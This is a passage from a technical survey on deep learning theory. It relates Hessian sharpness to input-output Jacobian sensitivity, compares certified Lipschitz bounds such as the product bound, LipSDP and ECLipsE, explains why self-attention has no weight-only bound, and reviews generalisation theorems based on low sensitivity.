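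Chen and colleagues restrict their theory to squared error for this reason and suggest two ways around the problem. The first is label smoothing, which replaces the targets 0 and 1 with slightly less extreme values so that the best scores are finite. They note that the logistic loss with smoothed labels has the same minimisers as a corresponding squared-error problem. The second is to take a network trained with cross-entropy and compute its sharpness with squared error.

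They did the latter for the vision transformers, after adding a sigmoid, which squeezes each score into the range from 0 to 1. These outputs also flatten out when the scores are large, which reduces both the weight gradients and the input gradients. Differences in confidence between models could therefore produce some of the correlation between sharpness and sensitivity by themselves.

### Curvature before the end of training

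The derivations so far need squared error and, for most activations, a network that already fits its data. In *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation*, MacDonald, Valmadre and Lucey (2023) wanted a connection that holds throughout training and also for cross-entropy, and they gave up the inequality to get it. They measure curvature by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian instead of its trace, and sensitivity by the largest Jacobian norm over the sample.

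They start by splitting the Hessian into two parts, as in the formula for a general loss above. The part with $H_\ell$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix. It contains only first derivatives of the network, and earlier measurements by other researchers had found that its largest eigenvalues closely track those of the full Hessian. The Gauss-Newton matrix has one row and column per weight. But it has the same nonzero eigenvalues as a smaller matrix with one row and column per output and sample, which up to a factor $1/n$ is

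$$Q\left(\sum_{l=1}^{L} J_L\cdots J_{l+1}\;P_l P_l^\top\;J_{l+1}^\top\cdots J_L^\top\right)Q .$$

Here $J_l$ is the Jacobian of layer $l$ with respect to its input, $P_l$ is the layer's derivative with respect to its own weights, and $Q$ is the square root of $H_\ell$. The input-output Jacobian of the whole network is $J_L\cdots J_2J_1$. The intuition behind the approach is that large layer Jacobians tend to make both expressions large. However, the sum does not contain $J_1$, the Jacobian of the first layer. $J_1$ corresponds to the factor $\|W\|_2$ in the first-layer inequality. Ma and Ying had to supply that factor separately because the weight gradient does not contain it.

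On this basis, MacDonald and colleagues propose an ansatz, or working assumption, that under certain conditions a growing input-output Jacobian causes the largest Hessian eigenvalue to grow, and a falling eigenvalue causes the Jacobian to shrink. They list the lack of a rigorous proof as a limitation. The ansatz does not imply that high curvature means high sensitivity, since curvature can be large for other reasons. In the running example, halving $W$ and doubling $V$ raises the largest eigenvalue from 15.5 to 37.2 but leaves the Jacobian unchanged.

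MacDonald and colleagues mainly use the ansatz to explain progressive sharpening, the tendency of the largest Hessian eigenvalue to rise during early training. A network that has to give different answers at nearby inputs must become steep somewhere, so its Jacobian has to grow as it fits the data. The ansatz then predicts that the curvature will grow as well. If so, bringing the targets closer together should weaken both effects. They tested this by training VGG11 and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with three levels of label smoothing, which brings the targets closer together. The Jacobian and the largest eigenvalue rose less when the labels were smoother.

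The exceptions correspond to the other factors in the sum, and MacDonald and colleagues ran an experiment on each.

**The loss function, through $Q$.** When MacDonald and colleagues trained VGG11 with ordinary SGD, smoother labels again went with less growth in both quantities during the first epoch (one pass through the data). This pattern did not last over 90 epochs. Without label smoothing, the scores kept growing, and both $Q$ and the largest eigenvalue fell to zero. With smoothing, the largest eigenvalue levelled off above zero. The Jacobian of the softmax probabilities collapsed as well. MacDonald and colleagues warn against reading this as a collapse of the Lipschitz constant, since the network still separates the classes and so must be steep somewhere between the training points.

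The derivative of a layer with respect to its own weights, $P_l$, consists of the activations from the previous layer, so larger inputs mean more curvature. MacDonald and colleagues trained three-layer networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images after multiplying the pixel values by 0.5, 1 or 1.5. Smaller inputs lie closer together, so the Jacobian had to grow more. It did, but the largest eigenvalue grew less. The first-layer inequality has $\|x\|$ in the denominator for the same reason. With small inputs, a modest weight gradient is compatible with a large input gradient.

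For the exception, the missing first layer $J_1$, they repeated an earlier experiment by Sameera Ramasinghe and colleagues in which small networks learn a curve through eight points, starting from either a wiggly or a smooth function. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Activation and start | Jacobian norm | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | First-layer weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, wiggly | 122 | 14,211 | 9.61 |
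| ReLU, smooth | 43 | 9,922 | 9.56 |
| Gaussian, wiggly | 327 | 13,518 | 9.09 |
| Gaussian, smooth | 84 | 18,354 | 0.56 |

The smoother fit had lower curvature with ReLU, as the ansatz predicts, but higher curvature with Gaussian activations. MacDonald and colleagues suggest that the tiny first layer of the smooth Gaussian networks forced the later layers to be steeper, and only the later layers count towards the Hessian. They add that the runs varied too much for a firm conclusion, and the two Gaussian eigenvalues are within about one standard deviation of each other.

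A linear model $f(x) = Wx$ illustrates the missing first layer, because its first layer is its only one. Its Jacobian is $W$, which changes as the model learns. With squared error, its sharpness is the number of outputs times the average squared length of the inputs, which does not depend on $W$. MacDonald and colleagues use this to explain why linear models show no progressive sharpening, and why very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models, show little. In the chain from $A$ to $D$, the step from $C$ to $D$ is exact for a linear model, yet sharpness gives no information about sensitivity, which depends only on the factor $\|W\|_2$.

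## Bounding sensitivity by the singular values and norms of each layer

The first-layer inequality separates the first weight matrix from the rest of the Jacobian. Separating every weight matrix in the same way gives a bound that depends only on the weights. This bound holds at every input and for any loss, whether or not the network fits the training data, and computing it requires no gradients. However, it can exceed the actual sensitivity by many orders of magnitude.

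### The Jacobian as a chain of matrices

Take a ReLU network with weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_L$ and a ReLU after each one except the last. At a given input $x$, every hidden unit is either active, with slope 1, or inactive, with slope 0. Let $D_l(x)$ be the diagonal matrix that has a 1 for each active unit of hidden layer $l$ and a 0 for each inactive one. The chain rule then gives

$$J(x) = W_L\,D_{L-1}(x)\,W_{L-1}\cdots D_1(x)\,W_1 .$$

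Only the diagonal matrices depend on the input. The biases affect the Jacobian only through which units are active.

In the running example, with $W = \mathrm{diag}(3, 0.5)$ and $V = \mathrm{diag}(0.5, 3)$, both units are active at $(1,1)$, so $J = VW$. At $(1,-1)$ the second unit is off, so $J = \mathrm{diag}(1.5, 0)$.

The bound follows from two facts. The spectral norm of a product is at most the product of the spectral norms, which the first-layer inequality also used, and $\|D_l(x)\|_2 \le 1$, because a 0/1 diagonal matrix only keeps or erases entries. Applying both along the chain gives the product bound:

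$$\|J(x)\|_2 \;\le\; \prod_{l=1}^{L}\|W_l\|_2 .$$

The right-hand side is the same for every $x$, so it bounds MLS, the sample-maximum Jacobian norm and the Lipschitz constant. In the example it is $3 \times 3 = 9$, six times the true sensitivity of 1.5. The argument also works from any hidden layer onwards, so it bounds NMLS too. In the example, the true NMLS is 4.5 and this bound is $9 + 3 = 12$, about as loose as the sharpness-based bound of 12.3.

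The bound needs small changes for other architectures. Luo and colleagues give the largest slope of the GELU activation as about 1.13, so each GELU layer multiplies the bound by 1.13. A residual block $x + \phi(x)$ contributes a factor of 1 plus the Lipschitz constant of $\phi$. If $\phi$ is the two-layer example, this factor is 10, while the block's true sensitivity at positive inputs is 2.5. For a convolution, the product uses the matrix of the whole map from image to image, in which each kernel weight appears once per position. Unlike the sharpness inequality, this bound still holds with weight sharing.

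### Frobenius norms and weight decay

Replacing each spectral norm by the Frobenius norm can only raise the bound. The geometric mean of the squared norms is in turn at most their arithmetic mean, and so

$$\prod_{l}\|W_l\|_2 \;\le\; \prod_{l}\|W_l\|_F \;\le\; \left(\frac1L\sum_{l}\|W_l\|_F^2\right)^{L/2} .$$

The sum on the right is the sum of all squared weights, which is what weight decay penalises. Weight decay therefore lowers an upper bound on the sensitivity, and this bound falls steeply in a deep network. With 20 weight matrices, halving the sum divides the bound by about 1,000.

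That limit can be very loose. In the example the three quantities are 9, 9.25 and 9.25, so the Frobenius version loses little. But a $100 \times 100$ identity matrix has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm 10, so ten such layers give a Frobenius product of $10^{10}$ for a map that does not stretch any input. For the last expression to be small in a deep network, the average squared Frobenius norm per layer must be close to 1, which is a severe restriction on layers with hundreds of units.

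The spectral norm of a convolutional layer can exceed the Frobenius norm of its kernel. For example, the kernel $(1,-1)$ on a ring of four pixels has a Frobenius norm of 1.41, but the map it defines has a spectral norm of 2. The Frobenius norm of the full matrix, 2.83, does bound the spectral norm, but it counts each weight four times, whereas weight decay counts each weight once.

### Where the slack comes from

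The product of the layers' norms equals the norm of their product only if the direction in which each layer's output is stretched most is also the direction that the next layer stretches most. In the example, these two directions are perpendicular, which accounts for the whole gap between 1.5 and 9.

The product bound's looseness compounds with depth. Ten copies of the two-layer block, stacked with a ReLU between copies, form a network with 20 weight matrices. On positive inputs every unit is active, and the Jacobian is $1.5^{10} \approx 58$ times the identity. Negative inputs only switch units off, so the Lipschitz constant is also about 58. The product bound is $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion, or 60 million times too large.

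Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, consider layers whose largest singular value is much larger than the rest and whose top singular vectors point in random directions. In a wide network, each activation layer then multiplies the norm by about $1/\pi$ relative to the product bound, even with the set of active units that makes the norm as large as possible. This is because the overlap of two unit vectors is a sum of products of entries, and the best choice of active units keeps only the positive products. For random directions, half the products are positive, and they add up to about $1/\pi$. With five weight matrices and four activation layers, the bound is about $\pi^4 \approx 97$ times too large. Scaman and Virmaux present this as a best case for tightening the bound, since the singular vectors of real layers are not independent and the other singular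 values are not negligible.

**Inactive units.** If we replace $V$ with a copy of $W$, the layers are aligned. At $(1,1)$ the sensitivity is 9 and the product bound is exact. At $(-1,1)$ the first unit is off, which blocks the direction that both layers stretch most. The Jacobian is then $\mathrm{diag}(0, 0.25)$, and the sensitivity is 0.25.

Switching a unit off can also raise the sensitivity, because units may cancel each other. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is zero everywhere, but its weight matrices each have norm $\sqrt2$, so the product bound is 2. Switching off only one of the two units would make the slope 1 or −1, but no input does this.

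MLS is an average over the training samples, whereas the product bound has to hold at every input. Suppose 99 of the aligned network's 100 training inputs have a negative first coordinate and a positive second one, and both coordinates of the last input are positive. The MLS is then about 0.34, although the Lipschitz constant and the product bound are both 9. So even a perfect estimate of the Lipschitz constant can be a poor estimate of MLS.

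A linear network has no inactive units and has the same Jacobian at every input, so the product bound is exact as long as the top output direction of each layer is the top input direction of the next. A ReLU network can also reach the bound, but only if some input keeps the relevant units active in every layer.

### Tighter certified bounds

Power iteration can measure MLS directly, so measuring it doesn't require a tighter bound. Certified bounds matter when a claim covers untested inputs, as with the Lipschitz constant and generalisation theorems that contain the product bound. In principle, one could try every pattern of active and inactive units and take the largest norm, but Pintore and Després (2024) point out in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* that the number of patterns doubles with each additional unit.

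Patrick Combettes and Jean-Christophe Pesquet found a way to use the norms of partial products, in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators* (2019). Pintore and Després give a short proof. Write each diagonal matrix as $D = \tfrac12(I + Z)$, where the entries of $Z$ lie between −1 and 1, so $\|Z\|_2 \le 1$. With two layers,

$$\|VDW\|_2 = \tfrac12\|VW + VZW\|_2 \;\le\; \tfrac12\big(\|VW\|_2 + \|V\|_2\|W\|_2\big).$$

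The first term contains the product of the matrices themselves, so it reflects their misalignment. In the example, the bound is $\tfrac12(1.5 + 9) = 5.25$. With more layers, multiplying out gives one term for every way of cutting the chain of weight matrices into consecutive runs, and the bound is the average of these terms. The bound is never larger than the product bound and never smaller than the norm of the network with its activations removed.

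For the 20-layer stack, the average has $2^{19}$ terms, but one can compute it recursively from the norms of the 210 runs of consecutive layers. The result is about 532,000, which is more than 6,000 times smaller than the product bound but still 9,000 times too large.

Combettes and Pesquet also show that, under a positivity condition, the network has the same Lipschitz constant as the linear network without activations. In the simplest case, no weight is negative, so switching off a unit can only shrink entries of a non-negative matrix, which never raises its spectral norm. The weights in the example are all non-negative, so its Lipschitz constant is $\|VW\|_2 = 1.5$. Trained networks usually have weights of both signs.

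**Semidefinite programming.** Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, use the limits on the activation's slope directly, in a method called LipSDP. Take any two inputs. Let $\Delta x$ be the difference between them, $\Delta u_b$ the difference in what reaches hidden unit $b$, and $\Delta r_b$ the difference in that unit's output. The slope of a ReLU between any two points lies between 0 and 1, so $\Delta r_b$ lies between 0 and $\Delta u_b$, and therefore

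$$\Delta r_b\,(\Delta u_b - \Delta r_b) \ge 0 .$$

Now give each unit a multiplier $\lambda_b \ge 0$ and look for a number $\gamma$ such that, with $\Delta u = W\Delta x$,

$$\gamma\,\|\Delta x\|^2 - \|V\Delta r\|^2 \;\ge\; 2\sum_b \lambda_b\,\Delta r_b\,(\Delta u_b - \Delta r_b)$$

for all vectors $\Delta x$ and $\Delta r$, including those that no ReLU could produce. For the differences that do occur, the right-hand side is at least zero. The output then changes by at most $\sqrt\gamma\,\|\Delta x\|$, which makes $\sqrt\gamma$ a certified Lipschitz bound. Both sides are quadratic, so the condition amounts to a certain matrix having no negative eigenvalue. Finding the smallest $\gamma$ is a semidefinite program, a type of problem for which solvers can find the global optimum.

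In the example, the multipliers $0.25$ and $9$ allow $\gamma = 2.25$. The left-hand side minus the right-hand side is then

$$(1.5\,\Delta x_1 - 0.5\,\Delta r_1)^2 + (1.5\,\Delta x_2 - 3\,\Delta r_2)^2 ,$$

which cannot be negative. The certified bound is $\sqrt{2.25} = 1.5$, the exact value. A version with just one multiplier per layer is faster but gives 4.63.

Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a more accurate version with constraints on pairs of units. Other researchers later found a counterexample showing that this version does not always give a valid upper bound, as Xu and Sivaranjani (2024) recall in *ECLipsE*. This makes much weaker the claim by Fazlyab and colleagues that their tightest bounds almost coincide with a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant.

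Xu and Sivaranjani give LipSDP's computational complexity as $O(n^4m^4)$ for $n$ hidden layers of $m$ units. In their tests on random networks with 80 units per layer and a 15-minute limit, the version of LipSDP with one multiplier per unit failed at 30 layers. Software based on the work of Combettes and Pesquet gave the tightest bounds on small networks but did not finish beyond 20 layers.

Xu and Sivaranjani's method, ECLipsE, splits the large program into one small program per layer and passes the next layer a matrix that summarises the earlier ones. This reduces the computation to order $nm^4$. A variant, ECLipsE-Fast, replaces each small program with a formula and reduces the computation to order $nm^3$. On a network with 50 layers of 1,000 units, it took under 16 seconds.

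The formula is short enough to work through by hand. Start with $M_1 = I$ and compute, for each layer but the last,

$$\lambda_k = \frac{1}{\|W_kM_k^{-1}W_k^\top\|_2}, \qquad M_{k+1} = 2\lambda_k I - \lambda_k^2\,W_kM_k^{-1}W_k^\top .$$

The bound is the square root of $\|W_LM_L^{-1}W_L^\top\|_2$. In the example, $\lambda_1 = 1/9$ and $M_2 = \mathrm{diag}(0.111, 0.219)$, so the bound is $\sqrt{9/0.219} \approx 6.41$.

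Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, noticed that the 1 in the numerator of $\lambda_k$ could be any number between 0 and 2. In the example, the best value is about 1.95, which gives a bound of 4.63, as good as LipSDP with one multiplier per layer. They also derived variants that set a separate multiplier for each unit from sums of matrix entries. One of these is exact in the example, but only because the matrices are diagonal. On four small networks trained on MNIST handwritten digits, the best variant lowered the bound by only 3% to 8%. They also show that the product bound corresponds to one admissible choice of multipliers in LipSDP, so LipSDP's optimum can never be worse than the product bound.

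Eigenvalue methods are another way to bound the sensitivity of larger networks. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes an eigenvalue method, EP-LipSDP, that preserves the optimal LipSDP bound. This helps only if the optimiser gets close to the optimum. In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests, an eigenvalue method called LipDiff returned values 10 to 100 times the product bound, even on networks of moderate size.

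The table applies several of these methods to the example and to the 20-layer stack. Scaman and Virmaux's SeqLip improves on the product bound. It divides each matrix's singular values between its two neighbouring activation layers and finds the worst activation pattern for each layer separately. For wide layers it needs a greedy search, which Fazlyab and colleagues warn may return a value below the true constant.

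| Method | Two layers | 20 layers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| True Lipschitz constant | 1.5 | 58 | NP-hard in general |
| Product bound | 9 | 3.5 billion | one spectral norm per layer |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 6.41 | 6.2 million | order $nm^3$ |
| Combettes–Pesquet, partial products | 5.25 | 532,000 | one norm per run of consecutive layers |
| SeqLip | 1.5 | 141 | up to $2^m$ patterns per layer |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per unit | 1.5 | 58 | order $n^4m^4$ |

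The bounds above cover every possible input, whereas *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) bounds sensitivity within a ball around one input, where many units cannot switch on or off. In the example network, with a ball of radius 0.5 around $(1,-1)$, the second unit receives −0.5 at the centre. This can change by at most $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ within the ball, so the unit stays off. The first unit receives 3, which can change by at most 1.5, so it stays on. The network is therefore linear on the whole ball, and its Jacobian there is exactly $\mathrm{diag}(1.5, 0)$. In larger networks, the algorithm works layer by layer, narrowing the range of possible slopes for each unit in a layer before moving to the next.

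For a 30-layer network with 128 units per layer, the product bound was $3.07 \times 10^{10}$ and the Jacobian norm at the centre of the ball was 0.0015. As the ball shrank, the certified bound fell by many orders of magnitude and approached the Jacobian norm. The most accurate version of the certified bound dropped sharply at a radius of 1/25, and a version that is faster to compute dropped sharply at 1/125. But on a ball that small, the certified bound gives little information beyond the Jacobian at the centre, which one can compute directly.

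### Why attention has no such bound

The product argument requires each layer to have a finite Lipschitz constant that depends only on its weights. The attention layers of transformers, the networks used in current language models, do not have one. An attention layer takes a sequence of vectors, called tokens, and replaces each with a weighted average of all of them. The weights of this average come from a softmax over dot products between tokens, so the layer multiplies the input by itself.

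Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that the Jacobian of a dot-product self-attention layer is unbounded. Their argument is easiest to follow when the tokens are single numbers $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and all weights equal 1. If $x_1 = 0$, its dot product with every token is zero, so the first output is the plain average of the tokens. A small change in $x_1$ gives more weight to tokens with the same sign as the change. The derivative of the first output with respect to $x_1$ is $1/N$ plus the variance of the tokens, which grows without limit as the tokens move further apart.

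The derivative is $0.5 + 25 = 25.5$ with tokens 0 and 10, and 2,500.5 with tokens 0 and 100. The weights are the same in both cases, so no bound on the sensitivity can depend only on the weights. Maximum local sensitivity is still finite because it uses the Jacobian only at the training inputs.

There are two ways to get a finite bound. Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with the negative squared distance between tokens, and require the two matrices that produce the scores to be equal. The resulting layer has a Lipschitz bound that grows with the sequence length roughly as $\sqrt N\log N$. The other way is to keep dot-product attention and limit the inputs, which is the approach of *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025). Bounds of this kind contain the size of the input as well as the weights. Luo and colleagues list one from 2025 for a single attention head:

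$$\|W_V\|_2\left(\|P\|_2 + 2\,\|x\|_2^2\,\|A\|_2\,\max_i\|\mathrm{diag}(P_i) - P_i^\top P_i\|_2\right).$$

Here $P$ is the matrix of attention weights, $P_i$ its $i$-th row, $A$ the scaled product of the two score matrices, and $W_V$ the matrix applied to the tokens before averaging. The last norm is close to zero if token $i$ attends to a single token and reaches 0.5 if it splits its attention evenly between two. For the tokens 0 and 10, the formula gives about 101, four times the true Jacobian norm of 25.5. Such factors can be multiplied across a transformer's layers, but the result holds only for a limited set of inputs and requires a bound on how large the tokens can get at each layer.

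### What rescaling changes

Layer rescaling multiplies one spectral norm by a factor and divides another by the same factor, so it changes neither the product bound nor MLS. It can change sharpness and the sum of squared weights. For example, halving $W$ and doubling $V$ raises the sum from 18.5 to 39.3.

Rescaling individual ReLU units can change the product bound without changing the function. This means multiplying the weights into a unit by a positive factor and dividing the weights out of it by the same factor. In the example, rescaling both units until their incoming and outgoing weights are equal turns both matrices into $\sqrt{1.5}$ times the identity, which removes the misalignment and makes the product bound exact.

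| Quantity | Original | $W$ halved, $V$ doubled | Each unit balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLS | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per unit | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Product bound | 9 | 9 | 1.5 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 9.25 | 9.25 | 3 |
| Sum of squared weights | 18.5 | 39.3 | 6 |

LipSDP gives the same answer in every column because its multipliers can absorb the factor for each unit.

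Of all the rescaled versions of a network, the balanced one has the smallest sum of squared weights, so weight decay pushes the network towards it. If training took the example from the first column to the last, the penalty would fall by two thirds and the product bound sixfold, while the network computed the same function throughout. A falling product bound under weight decay is therefore not enough to show that a network has become less sensitive, and one has to measure the Jacobian instead.

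## Theorems that turn low sensitivity into a generalisation guarantee

A low MLS does not by itself guarantee good predictions. Suppose 50,000 training inputs are drawn at random from the unit cube in ten dimensions, and each is labelled +1 or −1 by a coin toss. Let $f$ equal the label everywhere within 0.005 of a training input, fall linearly to zero at a distance of 0.01, and be zero elsewhere. This function fits all the training data. It is also flat at every training input, so its MLS, sample-maximum Jacobian norm and geometric complexity are all zero. But the regions where it is nonzero fill only about $10^{-15}$ of the cube, so it gives practically every new input a score of zero.

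Any theorem that derives good generalisation from low sensitivity has to rule out functions like this coin-toss function. Some theorems assume that almost every new input lies near a training input, and add a penalty for changes in the Jacobian between the two. Others limit the family of functions that training could have produced, usually through the sizes of the weights, and compare the sensitivity with the margin.

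### Training data that cover the inputs

MacDonald and colleagues prove the most direct result. They assume that the targets come from a true function $g$ with Lipschitz constant $C_g$, that the network $f$ fits every training target exactly, and that every possible input lies within a distance $\delta$ of some training input. Then the average error on new inputs satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-g(x)\| \;\le\; \delta\,\Big(C_g + \max_i\big(\|J(x_i)\|_2 + V_i\big)\Big).$$

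Here $V_i$ is the largest difference, in spectral norm, between the Jacobians at any two points within $\delta$ of $x_i$. The Jacobian norm within $\delta$ of $x_i$ is therefore at most $\|J(x_i)\|_2 + V_i$. The proof repeats the first section's argument about two functions that diverge between a training input and a new one, with this sum in place of the network's Lipschitz constant.

Because of the term $V_i$, the coin-toss function is not a counterexample to the theorem. When $\delta$ exceeds 0.005, the ball around a training input contains slopes of 200 in opposite directions, so $V_i$ is 400 even though the Jacobian at the training input is zero. In a ReLU network the Jacobian jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, so $V_i$ can be large for these networks too. MacDonald and colleagues knew of no work that had measured this term for real networks.

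The proof assumes an exact fit, but a classifier trained with cross-entropy never reaches targets of 0 and 1, because softmax probabilities lie strictly between them. If every training output is within $\ell$ of its target, the same proof works with $\ell$ added to the bound. Noisy labels are a bigger problem, since two nearly identical inputs with different labels make $C_g$ very large.

MacDonald and colleagues show that, for inputs spread evenly over a smooth surface of dimension $d_0$, which can be much smaller than the input dimension, the radius $\delta$ shrinks in proportion to $(\log n/n)^{1/d_0}$ as the number of samples $n$ grows. They also work out the constant for a solid unit cube. The table shows the rate for 50,000 samples, first without the constant and then with it, at 95% confidence.

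| Dimension $d_0$ | $(\log n/n)^{1/d_0}$ | Guaranteed radius $\delta$ | Distance from the cube's centre to a corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.038 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 1.61 | 1.58 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 4.35 | 2.74 |

In ten dimensions, the guaranteed radius is already so large that a single training point at the centre would cover the whole cube. The actual radius is smaller, but halving it still takes about 1,000 times as much data in ten dimensions and about a billion times as much in 30.

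MacDonald and colleagues acknowledge that most generalisation bounds shrink faster than theirs, like $1/\sqrt n$, but their bound has no term for the richness of the family of functions, the term that makes many other bounds so loose for neural networks. They expect the rate to be useful because standard datasets have a low intrinsic dimension. They also show that if a generator network produces the data from points in a low-dimensional cube, the result still holds with $\delta$ multiplied by the generator's Lipschitz constant.

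**Starting from SGD.** Ma and Ying had earlier proved a theorem of this type for networks with one output. Their bound contains the settings of the training algorithm where MacDonald and colleagues have the Jacobian. It reads

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x)-g(x)\big)^2 \;\le\; 2\delta^2\big(d\,G^2 + C_g^2\big) + 4M^2\varepsilon ,$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs, $M$ is a limit on the absolute values of $f$ and $g$, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of new inputs that lie further than $\delta$ from all training data. The quantity $G$ limits the input gradient near the training data:

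$$G = \frac{c\,\|W_1^\top\|_{2s}}{\min_i\|x_i\|_{2s}}\left(\Big(\frac{2nP}{b}\Big)^{\frac{1}{2s}}\sqrt{\frac{2b}{\eta}}+1\right).$$

Here $P$ is the number of weights, $b$ the batch size, $\eta$ the learning rate and $W_1$ the first weight matrix. The subscript $2s$ marks a version of the usual norm with powers of $2s$ in place of squares.

The formula comes from three steps:

1. SGD can settle at a minimum only if the randomness of its batches does not keep throwing it out. Ma and Ying call a minimum stable to order $s$ if, in a linear approximation of the training dynamics, the $s$-th moments of the weights' displacement stay bounded.
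2. At such a minimum, the average over samples of the $2s$-th power of the output's derivative with respect to any single weight is at most $2^s b^{s-1}/\eta^s$. A higher learning rate therefore forces smaller weight gradients.
3. The first-layer inequality turns the limit on weight gradients into a limit on input gradients. To extend it from the training inputs to their surroundings, Ma and Ying assume that a small change in the weights can multiply the weight gradient by a factor of at most about $c$.

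The assumption about $c$ plays the same role as $V_i$ in the other theorem.

The bound tends to zero with more data only if $\delta$ shrinks faster than $n^{-1/(2s)}$. Ma and Ying state that this happens when the data's dimension is below $s$, although the covering rate implies that a dimension below $2s is enough. Data on a 30-dimensional surface would then need stability to order 16 or more. MacDonald and colleagues also object that the theorem uses only the final learning rate, so it cannot explain why networks that start with a high rate and finish with a low one generalise better than networks trained with a low rate throughout.

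Flat minima can generalise even when the training data do not cover the input space. *Flatness and Generalization* (Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar, 2026) studies Gaussian inputs with as many samples $n$ as input dimensions $d$. A new input is then about $\sqrt{2d}$ away from every training input, further than a typical input's length. The labels depend on only a few directions in input space, and a two-layer network with at least $n$ hidden units learns them.

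Vardhan and colleagues prove that every interpolating network whose sharpness is within a constant factor of the lowest possible value has a low test loss. They assume that each label is a sum of functions, each depending on one direction of the input, with little noise, and that the network can approximate them well. They also describe interpolating networks whose first-layer weights point in the wrong directions. With ReLU, the sharpness of these networks is at least about $\sqrt n$ times the minimum, however the weights are rescaled.

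This theorem relies on the structure of the labels and does not involve the input-output Jacobian. The Gaussian inputs also matter, because for inputs whose entries are all +1 or −1, other researchers have constructed networks that are as flat as possible and still generalise badly.

### How far an input can move before its label flips

For a classifier, the error in the scores matters only when it changes the predicted class. Let $q$ be the margin at a training input and $\Lambda$ the largest Jacobian norm in the region around it. A move of length $t$ changes the output vector by at most $\Lambda t$. The gap between two scores changes by at most $\sqrt2$ times as much, with equality when one score rises and the other falls by the same amount. The label therefore cannot flip within a distance of

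$$r = \frac{q}{\sqrt2\,\Lambda} .$$

For the constant Jacobian from the first section, with rows $(3,0)$ and $(4,5)$, a margin of 1 gives a radius of $r = 0.105$, while the true distance to the decision boundary is 0.196. Sokolić and colleagues base their generalisation theorem on this radius but print its factor of $\sqrt2$ in the numerator. That would give 0.211, which is more than the true distance, so the factor belongs in the denominator.

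They also list looser versions that replace $\Lambda$ with the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms or Frobenius norms. In the two-layer running example, the input $(1,-1)$ has a margin of 1.5, and it must move a distance of at least 1 before its label can change. The Jacobian bound guarantees that the label stays the same within a distance of 0.71. The guaranteed distance falls to 0.118 with the product of spectral norms and 0.115 with the product of Frobenius norms.

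To get from this radius to a generalisation bound, Sokolić and colleagues use a theorem by Huan Xu and Shie Mannor. Divide all possible examples into $K$ cells, so that a training example and any new example in the same cell are either both classified correctly or both misclassified. Then, with probability at least $1-\tau$, the gap between training and test error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2 + 2\ln(1/\tau)}{n}} .$$

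Then only the frequencies of the cells can differ between the training set and new data, and they differ little when there are many more samples than cells. If every training input has a flip radius above $r$, balls of radius $r/2$ can serve as cells, because any two points in a ball are at most $r$ apart. The number of cells $K$ is the number of classes times the number of balls. On a surface of dimension $d_0$, the number of balls is at most $(2A/r)^{d_0}$, where $A$ describes the size and shape of the surface.

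Suppose there are ten classes, the surface has ten dimensions and $2A/r = 4$. There are then about 10 million cells, and with 50,000 samples the bound is about 17, which is useless because the error cannot exceed 1. Halving the sensitivity at the same margin doubles $r$, which reduces the number of cells to 10,240 and the bound to about 0.53. The bound therefore depends strongly on both the sensitivity and the dimension of the data.

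The bound does not grow with depth or width as long as $\Lambda$ stays the same. An earlier bound by Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues doubled with each additional layer even when the product of the Frobenius norms was fixed. However, the theorem requires a large flip radius at every training input, so a single input with a small margin or a steep function around it makes the bound useless. The size of the region that defines $\Lambda$ is the unknown flip radius, and Sokolić and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot compute this region. The coin-toss function does not contradict the theorem, because its flip radius is 0.01 and the number of cells is extremely large.

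### Bounds on whole families of networks

The classical approach covers functions rather than inputs. It limits the weights and uses a finite list of networks such that every network within the limits is close, on the training inputs, to one on the list. If the list is short, it is unlikely that any network within the limits fits the training data well by luck.

Wei and Ma (2019), in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, explain where sensitivity enters the argument. One builds the list layer by layer, replacing each weight matrix with a nearby one. The later layers can amplify the error from replacing layer $l$ by up to their combined Lipschitz constant. Since the argument has to work for every network within the limits, one has to bound this constant by the product of the later layers' norms.

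Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, obtained the best-known bound of this type. The thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) writes it, without logarithmic factors, in a form that simplifies to

$$\text{test error} \;\le\; \hat L_\gamma + \tilde O\!\left(\frac{R}{\gamma\sqrt n}\,\prod_l\|W_l\|_2\,\Big(\sum_l\Big(\frac{\|W_l\|_{2,1}}{\|W_l\|_2}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}\right).$$

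Here $R$ is the length of the longest input, and $\hat L_\gamma$ is a training loss that also penalises correct predictions with a margin below $\gamma$. The norm $\|W_l\|_{2,1}$ treats the matrix as a list of vectors and adds up their lengths. The product bound is the sensitivity term. It equals 9 in the running example, and the sum over layers multiplies it by 3.3.

This theorem assumes much less about the data than the covering theorems. The labels can be noisy, the network need not fit them, and new inputs can be far from the training data. The product of norms is necessary because otherwise multiplying all the scores by a large number would increase the margin $\gamma$ and shrink the bound. The product grows by the same factor as $\gamma$, so this scaling leaves the bound unchanged.

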